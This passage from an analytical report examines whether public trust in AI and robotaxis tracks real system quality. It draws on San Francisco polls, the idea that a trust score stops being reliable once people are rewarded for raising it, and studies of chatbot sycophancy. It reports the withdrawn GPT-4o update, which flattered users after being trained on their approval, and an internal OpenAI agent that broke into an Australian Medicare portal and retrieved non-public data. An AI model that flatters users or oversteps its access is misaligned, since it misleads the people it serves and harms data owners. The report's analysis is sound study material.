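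On 2 October, 11 days after the poll ended, a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then hit her and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the company had at first shown officials video that stopped before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next month.

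The collision happened too late to have lowered the 44%, although Cruise's earlier crashes may have. Support might have dropped to 30% that autumn and then recovered, or it might have risen steadily. GrowSF published no result between September 2023 and July 2025, so its polls don't show which happened. They also don't show how people reacted separately to the collision, the company's dishonesty and its withdrawal.

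Waymo had the next major failure on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), although the Chronicle's article mentions only hundreds. People had to retrieve at least 63 by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Waymo apologised at a public hearing but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car.

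Almost none of this would appear in a crash rate, which doesn't count a car that stops in front of an ambulance without hitting anything. Someone who trusted Waymo less after the blackout would have had a good reason, even if its crash rate had not risen.

In the Chronicle's poll, taken after the blackout, 70% of people who took a side were favourable. This suggests no lasting collapse in support, but it cannot rule out a moderate decline. If those with mixed feelings had been asked GrowSF's question and split evenly, support would have been about 62%, five points lower than in July 2025.

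After dozens of robotaxis got stuck in traffic following the Fourth of July fireworks, Mayor Daniel Lurie urged the state to adopt tougher standards before allowing further expansion (Axios, 2026). The state nevertheless approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area in August (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A week later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The Chronicle's article mentions none of these events, so its poll probably came before them.

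### San Franciscans and other Americans

People elsewhere in the United States sound far more wary. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in a driverless car, and 23% said they would be at least somewhat comfortable (*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time for *America meets the self-driving car* (2026). About 25% said they would be comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, and 22% walking or cycling near one.

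The motoring organisation AAA asks about trust directly. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% of American drivers in 2025 would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the sample as 888 people and the margin of error as 4.4 points, so the rise is only about two standard errors if the earlier survey was similar. Trust was still slightly below the 15% recorded in 2022.

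Comparing San Francisco's 67% with these figures would exaggerate the difference, because allowing other people to ride in a robotaxi takes less trust than getting into one. A national Marist Poll survey from July 2025, the same month as GrowSF's poll, allows a fairer comparison. It found that 31% of people in big cities were very likely to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 13% in small cities, 14% in suburbs and 3% in small towns. Living near robotaxis may partly explain the gap, but many big cities had none, and people in big cities may also differ in age and income. San Franciscans are probably more favourable than other Americans, but no survey shows by how much.

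The Los Angeles data are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good safety record produces trust. IIHS found a much larger safety advantage for driverless cars there than in San Francisco. Yet in the USC Schaeffer Center's survey of 1,280 Los Angeles residents, held between February and May 2026, only 9% considered driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. Ratings were also low for private cars (27%) and ride-shares with a driver (12%), and the gap between ride-shares and driverless cars could be due to chance. But if residents' ratings had followed crash rates, driverless cars would have scored well above both. Data from two cities with different survey questions are not enough to estimate how much trust changes with performance.

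### Why support rose

GrowSF attributes the rise to familiarity, reliability and safety. It also says that the strongest critics have been "won over by real-world performance", but two separate samples can't show whether individual critics changed their minds.

The safety explanation fits the reasons supporters gave, but people who came to like robotaxis for their convenience might also cite safety when asked why. IIHS published its comparison a year after the 2025 poll, so voters would have had to rely on Waymo's research, news coverage or their own observations. In Los Angeles, a good safety record has not convinced most people.

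The evidence for familiarity is stronger, at least if familiarity means riding in the cars. In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in one said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be comfortable riding alone. Even if riding caused that whole 51-point difference and raised support for robotaxis by as much as comfort, a 23-point rise in support would require 45% of San Francisco's voters to have taken their first ride between the two polls. The effect of riding is probably smaller than 51 points, since people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them.

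Seeing the cars every day could also reassure people who never ride. Merely knowing more about the technology seems to do little to raise confidence. According to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026), the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while the market research firm J.D. Power's index of confidence in the technology stayed at 39 out of 100.

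Cruise's exit could have raised support without changing anyone's opinion of Waymo. GrowSF's question names no company, so in 2023 voters were judging two fleets at once. Suppose 60% would have supported Waymo's cars and 28% Cruise's, and support on the general question fell halfway between, at 44%. It would then have risen to 60% once Cruise left. Such a rise would be at least partly warranted if Cruise's cars were more dangerous, because the average robotaxi would have become safer. The regulators' actions suggest that they were. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate and check this.

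A change in who was polled can explain only a small part of the rise. In September 2023, 21% of GrowSF's respondents called themselves progressive. In the Chronicle's poll, 25% of progressives and 54% of moderates thought self-driving cars were a good thing. With that 29-point gap, replacing every progressive in GrowSF's first sample with a moderate would have raised support by only about 6 points (0.21 × 29). The gap might be wider on GrowSF's question, but the second sample very likely included some progressives, which would make the effect smaller.

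The share of voters who thought San Francisco was heading in the right direction also rose, from 26% in 2021 to 64% in January 2026 (San Francisco Chamber of Commerce, *CityBeat 2026 Poll Results presented by United Airlines*, 2026). People who are happier with their city may be more tolerant of robotaxis on its streets.

Familiarity and Cruise's exit look like the most plausible main causes, but both took effect during the same 22 months, so the published polls cannot show how much each contributed. Asking about each company by name would have helped, because if Cruise's exit was the main cause, support for Waymo alone should have been high in 2023 and changed little afterwards. GrowSF or FM3 could still publish the 2023 and 2025 answers by age, ideology and neighbourhood. Larger rises in the areas that Waymo served first would suggest familiarity, while equal rises everywhere would fit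 Cruise's exit or the improved mood. GrowSF also found in 2023 that 51% viewed the tech industry favourably. If it repeated that question in 2025, the answers would show whether support for robotaxis had risen more than support for technology companies in general.

To test the safety explanation, researchers would need monthly crashes and mileage for every operator in every city. They could also show the IIHS results to a random half of a sample and see whether that half trusts Waymo's driving more. They could best test the familiarity explanation where Waymo has permission to operate but has not yet started. One such place is Sacramento, which Waymo's August approval also covered and where Cruise's exit would not complicate the results. Researchers could interview the same residents before and after Waymo arrives, ask whether they trust its cars to stop for them at a crossing, and record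 who has ridden in one. A similar panel in a city without robotaxis would show how much opinion was changing anyway.

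## How measured trust can rise without a better system

Suppose a city promised to let a robotaxi company double its fleet once 70% of residents said in a poll that they trusted its cars. The company could stop its cars from blocking fire engines, or it could buy advertisements. Either might bring the figure to 70%, and the poll would not show which one had.

Rewarding people for raising a measure tends to make the measure less reliable, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control. Trust scores have the same weakness because they depend on more than a system's quality.

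### Quality and persuasion

Suppose a survey's trust score for a system is

trust = 0.4 × quality + 0.6 × persuasion

Quality is how well the system works, and persuasion covers everything else that makes people trust it, such as advertising or a friendly tone. One unit of money buys either one point of quality, which adds 0.4 points of trust, or three points of persuasion, which add 1.8. A manager whose bonus depends on trust will buy persuasion. Spending ten units on persuasion raises trust by 18 points and leaves quality unchanged, while spending them on quality would raise quality by ten points and trust by four.

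These numbers are invented, but the result requires only that persuasion raises measured trust more per dollar than quality does. At these prices, the manager would prefer quality only if it had more than 75% of the weight in the score. Even a manager who isn't cynical could end up with much the same result by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise the score.

The trust score might have looked like a good measure before anyone offered a bonus. If persuasion was the same for every system, systems with ten more points of quality had four more points of trust, so quality and trust were perfectly correlated. Trust in this model would also pass the causal test of warranted trust, because making the system worse would lower trust.

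The manager's choice can change if people later discover how good the system really is. Suppose they do so after k years, persuasion stops working, and trust equals quality from then on. Adding up the extra trust in each of n years, one unit of money produces

quality: 0.4k + (n − k)

persuasion: 1.8k

Quality is the better purchase if k is less than n/2.4. A manager who expects to stay for five years will buy quality if discovery will come within 25 months, but one who expects to leave after two years will buy it only if discovery will come within ten months. If discovery would come either after one year or never, the manager who expects to stay for five years will buy quality rather than persuasion only if the chance of discovery is above 73%.

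A backlash against the deception would strengthen the case for quality. But the manager may also be able to spend money on delaying discovery.

### Flattery and warmth

A chatbot's manner may be its easiest means of persuasion. Chatbots often flatter people or agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

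The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to approve or disapprove of what each person had done. Participants rated how capable and dependable the chatbot was (performance trust) and how honest and well-meaning it was (moral trust), each on a scale from 0 to 7.

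The approving chatbot scored 0.43 points (8%) higher on performance trust and 0.45 points (9%) higher on moral trust. People also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Afterward, they were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

In two other experiments, people read advice about imagined disputes in which the Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. People trusted the flattering advice more, even though it was worse by the Reddit users' judgement. Half of those who read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who read critical advice.

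The experiments don't show how much trust a company would gain by making a balanced chatbot flattering. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper. Some of the gap in trust may therefore come from people distrusting a chatbot that condemned them whatever they said. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

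The effect was also fairly small. Judging by its confidence interval, performance trust rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, whereas McGrath and colleagues found differences of 1.6 to 1.9 between descriptions of good and bad systems. People respond much more to quality than to flattery when someone tells them how good the system is. Users of a real chatbot rarely have that information, and Cheng and colleagues found that participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the flattering chatbot as the critical one.

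Training a system to sound friendlier can make it worse, even if nobody intends it to flatter. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. They tested the models before and after this training on 1,625 questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

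The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 4.9 points for general knowledge and 8.6 for medicine. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points. The paper's summary mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions.

Extra training alone did not cause the rise in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to sound cold, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests could easily miss the warm models' higher error rates.

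Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure how much people trusted the warm models, so their study shows a loss of quality but not whether trust rose. If trust does rise, the manager in the two-input model has a reason to accept the loss. A change of tone that adds three points of persuasion and removes two points of quality still raises trust by one point (1.8 − 0.8), more than the 0.4 points from improving the system.

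### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A real example is the version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and the model learns to produce answers that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

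Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Other evaluations also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide releases tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, said several journalists had contacted him about covering the story. He also quoted OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

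OpenAI relied on user approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. The trial with users was therefore a poor check, because any flattery that earned a thumbs-up in training would probably earn one in the trial too. The expert testers were more useful because nobody had trained the model to please them.

Approval differs from trust. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed to the flattery. But a company that trained a model on users' trust ratings would also risk teaching it to flatter them. Anyone judging such a company's trust figures should ask for the model's error rate over the same period and the results of a flattery test not used in its training.

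### Explanations, human-like design and labels

People often judge a system by its appearance or reputation rather than its results. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call anything that conveys how trustworthy a system is a trustworthiness cue. People can examine a cue carefully or apply a mental shortcut, such as "other people recommend it, so it must be good". They are more likely to take the shortcut when they lack the time, motivation or knowledge to look closely. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about websites, in which people mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue.

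Their paper presents a framework rather than an experiment, and the evidence varies by cue. The evidence on explanations is mixed. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their judgement, but in Schemmer and colleagues' study, explanations barely changed average trust.

The evidence that human-like design raises trust is weak. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave some people a warm, informal reply and others a neutral one with the same content. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the style had no clear overall effect on either kind of trust. The human-like style had a less positive effect on moral trust when the reply was flattering than when it was critical.

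A label had a much clearer effect in another experiment, in which 801 people read replies written by AI and the researchers told some of them that the author was a person. The false label raised performance trust by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09. Flattery raised each by 0.68, so the label raised moral trust at least as much as flattery did. People who knew that the replies came from AI trusted them less, but the replies changed their opinion of their own behaviour about as much.

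The label in that experiment described authorship rather than quality. A quality label deserves trust only to the extent that good systems are more likely than bad ones to have it. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and 90% of the safe ones but only 30% of the unsafe ones carry a safety label. A labelled system then has a 75% chance of being safe, so people are right to trust it more. If makers of unsafe systems learn to get the label just as easily, that chance falls to 50%, but people may keep trusting the label out of habit.

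Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive for a system's makers to provide, because these are harder to fake. But a rich company with a poor system can afford a beautiful interface, so a cue must also cost more to provide for a bad system than for a good one, for example because the maker must fix the system's faults before it can pass an inspection.

Researchers can detect a misleading cue by attaching it to both good and bad systems. If a label raises trust from 60 to 70 for a good system and from 55 to 65 for a bad one, it has added ten points to each without helping people tell the two apart.

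### Failures that people have not heard about

Even people who ignore every cue can't react to a failure that is kept secret. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

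| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach by this date |
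| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government revealed the agent had accessed non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the late disclosure. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

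Imagine a survey in July that asked Australians whether they trusted OpenAI to keep its agents under control. The breach would have changed average trust by

share who had heard of it × average change among those people

The share was zero, so the survey would have given the same result if the agent had never accessed the portal. Better wording or a larger sample could not have helped. Services Australia did not know about the breach either, and the documents show no sign that OpenAI had noticed it by July.

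Suppose that by October 60% of Australians had heard of the breach and trust among them had fallen by ten points. Average trust would be six points lower. Anyone who knew only the survey dates might blame something OpenAI had done in September. If the company had tightened its controls over the summer, trust would have fallen while its systems were improving.

Some trackers would show the fall even later. Roy Morgan's *Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand* ranks brands using interviews with 17,704 people over the 12 months to June 2026. If monthly net trust in OpenAI dropped by 12 points in October and stayed at that lower level, the 12-month average would fall by only one point that month and take a year to show the full drop. Distrust of OpenAI was already growing, so a later decline could not all be due to the breach.

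Roy Morgan's results for Optus, an Australian telecoms company, show the value of monthly figures. A network failure in September 2025 affected calls to the emergency number, and in October Optus was the country's most distrusted brand (Roy Morgan, 2025). Telecommunications was the most distrusted industry that month, but only the second most distrusted over the 12 months to September.

A company can lose trust by looking for its own failures. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records. A company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose, and could have ended the year with a better trust score despite having worse control of its agents.

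Readers can check for this problem by comparing a survey's interview dates with when failures became public. They can also check whether the operator is legally required to report failures, as robotaxi companies are for crashes. If it isn't, a period with no reported incidents is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

### Choosing the best figure

An organisation can also report a higher trust figure, without changing anyone's trust, by choosing which survey to cite. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports that public trust in AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. CARMA, a media analysis company, surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries for the 2026 figure. But Laughlin lists "Trust is declining even as usage rises" as a key finding, based mostly on evidence from the United States. An AI company could cite CARMA's survey and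 its critics could cite Laughlin, both accurately.

A single report can contain evidence that people trust AI brands and evidence that they distrust them. Laughlin puts 60% of AI brands in the most distrusted quarter of more than 3,000 brands, but also reports that the ten American AI brands have an average net trust above zero.

The table shows how some results from earlier surveys could support a flattering headline, and how a reader could tell.

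| Choice | Flattering figure | Less flattering figure | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 64% of Americans trust AI at least "a little" (Morning Consult) | 37% trust it "a lot" or "some" | The full question and the share giving each answer |
| Object | Net trust of +18 in ChatGPT (Morning Consult) | Net trust of −26 in AI, counting "a little" as distrust | Whether the question names what the headline names |
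| Sample | 80% of people who use AI daily trust the information it provides (NORC) | 50% of all adults do | Who could take part and how they joined |
| Date | Trust in businesses' use of AI rose 6 points from 2023 to 2026 (Gallup) | It fell 4 points from 2025 to 2026 | Every earlier wave, and what happened between them |
| Subgroup | Concern fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 from 2023 to 2026 (Pew) | It rose 13 points among adults under 30 | Results and sample sizes for every group |

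Comparisons with other countries need similar care. *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*, a press release from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, states that 51% of Australians had high or moderately high trust in public institutions in 2025, compared with an average of 40% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It adds that Australia scored above average on "six measures of confidence in AI" in government.

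The release says that Australia beat the average on 14 of 15 indicators for complex decision-making, but it doesn't say how many measures there were for AI. An above-average result can also still be low, as 30% would be against an average of 25%. The headline figure describes 2025, so it cannot reflect the Medicare breach.

An organisation that reports only its best result can show a rise in trust when none has occurred. Suppose it asks five questions of four age groups, with 250 people in each group every year, and that nobody's trust changes. About half of the people say yes to each question. The standard error of each yearly change is then 4.5 percentage points. If the 20 changes are independent, the largest rise will typically be about 8 points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one rise will pass the usual test of statistical significance.

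Readers who see only the winning result cannot tell from its margin of error that it was selected from several comparisons. They need to know how many comparisons the organisation made. The best safeguard is for the organisation to publish its questions, sampling plan and main comparison before the interviews start, so that anyone can check whether the headline result departs from them.

### How long unearned trust lasts

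A rise in trust without a better system may not last, because people gain experience, notice the system's failures and stop trusting it. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update three days after completing the release, which supports this view. Kahr and colleagues' experiments also support it, because trust in them depended partly on the AI's accuracy.

Experience can correct trust only if people recognise failures. Someone whose chatbot wrongly tells them that they were right in a quarrel may never apologise, and may blame their friend when the friendship ends. The GPT-4o update was so flattering that people noticed within days, but a subtler version might have stayed in use. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update, and it also sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

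Repeated spending on persuasion can be worthwhile even if its effect fades. Suppose the manager in the two-input model spends one unit every month on either persuasion or quality, persuasion loses a fifth of its effect each month, and improvements in quality last. The trust gained from persuasion levels off at 1.8/0.2 = 9 points, while the trust gained from quality grows by 0.4 points a month. Quality produces the larger gain only after 23 months, so a manager whose bonus depends on next year's survey would still choose persuasion.

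Nobody knows how fast trust gained from flattery, cues or labels fades, and no published study seems to have followed it for several months. Cheng and colleagues measured trust right after a single session, and asked whether people intended to return rather than recording whether they did.

There is even less evidence about whole populations. OpenAI's account shows that users' approval contributed to the development and release of a worse model to a very large number of people, but not that the model raised their trust. The Medicare breach shows that an entire country can be unaware of a failure for three months. No survey has shown a country's trust in AI rising because of flattery, human-like design or misleading labels.

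A rise in trust caused by flattery would be hard to spot. In the live experiment, flattery raised performance trust by about 6% of the scale's length. If it had the same effect on everyone who uses chatbots, about half of American adults, the national average would rise by about three points out of 100. Changes in the news, in the mix of users or in what people mean by "AI" could easily hide that.

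A company could directly measure how the effect of warmth on trust fades, because it can already give different versions of a chatbot to different users. It could randomly assign people to a warmer or a plainer version, after checking that both are equally accurate, and ask them every month for six months how much they trust the answers. If users trusted the warmer version more at first but the gap had closed by the sixth month, the effect of warmth would have faded with experience.

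Experience would teach Ruth much less. Her dealings with the benefits model may consist of one letter and one review. If the letter is polite and the review goes smoothly, she learns that the staff treated her well, but not how many other people with correct claims the model picked out for review.

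## Whether population trust can serve as an outcome measure

If a pollster phoned Ruth the day after a smooth review, her answer would slightly raise the department's trust figure, even though she had learned almost nothing about the model. Whether this does harm depends on what the government uses the figure for.

### Trust as an aim of government

Britain has made public trust an aim of its AI policy without setting a target level. In the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers commissioned, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford recommended that the government protect people from the most significant risks and "foster public trust in the technology". He also wanted the government to support AI assurance, meaning checks that systems work as claimed, "to increase trust and adoption". The plan calls for public computing capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030,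 but its recommendations on regulation and adoption include no figure or date for trust.

The UK Government's progress report a year later, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met. It includes a goal of teaching AI skills to 10 million workers by 2030 and an ambition to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, but no target or current figure for trust.

Canada gives trust a more prominent place. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), released in June as "AI for All", ministers call trust "the north star of this strategy" and cite Canada's trust ranking of 42nd out of 47 countries in the University of Melbourne study. However, they set no numerical target for trust. Their targets are for business adoption of AI, which should rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and for jobs, with adoption helping to create up to 250,000 by 2031.

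So both countries have said they want to raise trust, but neither has set a target for it. Officials therefore have less reason to manipulate the figure. But Canadian ministers also argue that people must trust AI before they will use it, and they have a target for use. An official responsible for reaching 60% adoption would have a reason to raise trust by whatever method was quickest.

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), the OECD recommends a more modest use of trust figures. It advises governments to use surveys alongside performance indicators, tracking attitudes to AI over time to see where government practice and public expectations diverge. It also hopes that good uses of AI will raise trust in public institutions, which would make trust a result of deployment as well as a way of monitoring it.

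### Arguments for and against

Supporters of measuring trust can point to people like Ruth, who cannot take their claims elsewhere and have few other ways to object. The public also seems to think that its opinion should count. In an Opinium poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, 46% thought public support should matter more than saving money in decisions about whether to deploy AI, and 18% thought the reverse (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*).

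Critics can accept that Ruth deserves a hearing but doubt that a trust score gives her one. The score averages her answer with those of other people, most of whom don't claim benefits, whereas an appeal or a complaint is about her own case. However, OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that while 35 of 36 member countries use AI in government, only eight have ways for citizens to give feedback or complain about it.

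Distrust may also reveal harms that technical tests miss. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on discussions that researchers held about Magic Notes, a tool that transcribes and summarises social workers' meetings. Participants had reservations about recording young people or victims of abuse. They also worried that social workers would gradually stop checking the summaries. Testing transcription accuracy would not have revealed either concern.

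These concerns came from the discussions, not the scores. Nesta found no statistically significant difference between the poll answers of social care recipients and those of the general public. In discussion, though, care recipients were more likely to question the accuracy of the notes social workers already take by hand, and they asked to help check the AI's summaries. Scores can still show where to hold such discussions. If trust suddenly fell among disabled claimants, the department would have good reason to investigate, even though the score could not show what was wrong.

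Governments usually give a more practical reason for wanting trust, which is that services fail if people avoid them. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) is subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption". The Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of that paper, *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*, warns that a lack of trust will undermine economic growth and leave disadvantaged groups behind.

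Knowles and Richards object to this line of reasoning because it treats distrust as an inconvenience. If adoption is the goal, whether a system deserves trust matters less than whether people can be persuaded, or even tricked, into using it. A department worried about avoidance could also measure it directly by counting how many eligible people apply for benefits. Supporters might reply that by the time applications fall, some people have already gone without money, so an earlier warning would be valuable. Measuring trust would provide that warning only if trust changes before behaviour does.

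The main objection to using trust as a measure of success is that distrust may be justified. The OECD describes how an algorithm led the Dutch government to wrongly accuse 26,000 families of fraud, disproportionately those with dual nationality or a migrant background. If officials had treated those families' distrust as the problem and reduced it, the families would have been worse off. Trust can also be misplaced, as it was on the Royal Majesty, so a high level of trust does not show that a system is safe.

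These examples count against trying to raise trust, but not against measuring it. A low trust figure among the Dutch families would have been accurate and useful. Critics can answer that once a government publishes a figure, someone will want to improve it, and persuasion may be the easiest way, as in the two-input model of quality and persuasion. But performance figures have the same weakness. If the DWP rewarded managers for the share of reviews that found an error, managers could raise that share by reviewing only the most obvious cases.

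An auditor can check a performance figure by re-examining a sample of claims, but nobody can tell from a trust score alone whether the system deserves that trust. Someone has to examine the system to find out. After that, the trust score mainly adds information that an audit cannot provide, such as whether people know about the system and which risks they are willing to accept.

### The OECD's question about six expectations

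The largest recent effort to measure confidence in governments' use of AI is the OECD's 2025 Survey on Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions. The OECD asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how sure they were that public bodies would achieve six outcomes if those bodies used AI in future. It counted ratings of 6 or more as confident. Its figures are averages across member countries, with each country weighted equally.

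| Expected outcome | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more confident that AI would make government efficient than that it would be fair or protect their privacy. The OECD found the same pattern across countries and demographic groups. A single figure for trust in government AI would hide this gap of about ten points.

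The OECD also counted how many of the six outcomes each person was confident about. The count was none for 35% of people, one or two for 25%, three or four for 19%, and five or six for 22%. The OECD calls the 35% "very skeptical", which is too strong for some of them, because a person who answered 5 or "don't know" to every item also counts as confident about none. Roughly a quarter of the answers to each item were of this kind, but the published averages don't show how many people gave only such answers.

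The count also shows that people's answers about the six outcomes are correlated. If people had judged each outcome independently, the percentages in the table imply that about 6% would have been confident about none and about 3% about five or six. The actual shares were 35% and 22%. Many people therefore seem to have a general attitude to government AI, or to government, that affects all their answers. Some of the correlation may also come from people ticking the same number for every outcome.

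Scepticism was more common among older and less educated people. Of those aged 50 and over, 41% were confident about none of the outcomes, compared with 24% of those aged 18 to 29. The figure was 42% among less educated people, 28% among the highly educated, and 40% among those who felt they might face discrimination, a group that includes people with particular reasons to worry about an unfair system.

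Individuals who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with more trusting populations were not consistently more optimistic. This can happen if countries also differ in something else that affects optimism. Suppose that 60% of people trust the government in country A and 30% do in country B. In A, people who trust the government are confident about 2.6 outcomes on average, and those who don't are confident about 1.6. In B, where digital services have worked better, the averages are 3.1 and 2.1. In both countries, people who trust the government are confident about one more outcome on average, yet the national average is 2.2 in A and 2.4 in B. A government comparing itself with its neighbours therefore cannot assume that trust in institutions explains the difference in optimism.

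The OECD then used regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic was associated with the count when the others were held constant. People who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more outcomes than similar people who did not, a large difference given that the average person was confident about only 2.2. People who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more outcomes, and those who expected public bodies to use personal data only for legitimate purposes were confident about 0.25 more.

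The result on regulation fits Knowles and Richards's argument that people judge whether anyone is policing AI. But respondents answered the survey only once, so it cannot show that better regulation would raise confidence. The same people may simply give the government high marks on everything. The OECD similarly suggests, in discussing emissions, that perceptions may depend less on each issue than on a general assessment of government. Yet it describes the regression as evidence of "drivers" and of the potential for a "virtuous cycle", which a single survey cannot establish.

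### Five tests for a trust figure

A trust figure would be a good outcome measure for a deployment if it covered what matters, changed when the system got better or worse, didn't depend on people's views on other subjects, predicted their later behavior, and stayed accurate when people were rewarded for raising it. No published figure seems to meet all five conditions, and some are much harder to meet than others.

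The OECD's question covers more of what matters than most. It includes fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight, which are all important to a benefit claimant and are missing from "How much do you trust AI?" But it leaves out whether decisions are correct and whether people can have mistakes put right. Counting the outcomes also gives them equal weight, so someone who expects only cheaper and better tailored services scores the same as someone who expects only fairness and privacy. And because the question is about future uses of AI in general, it doesn't directly measure trust in any system in operation. The question passes the test of coverage for confidence in government AI if its items are analysed separately, but not if they are combined into a single count. Neither version passes for a particular deployment.

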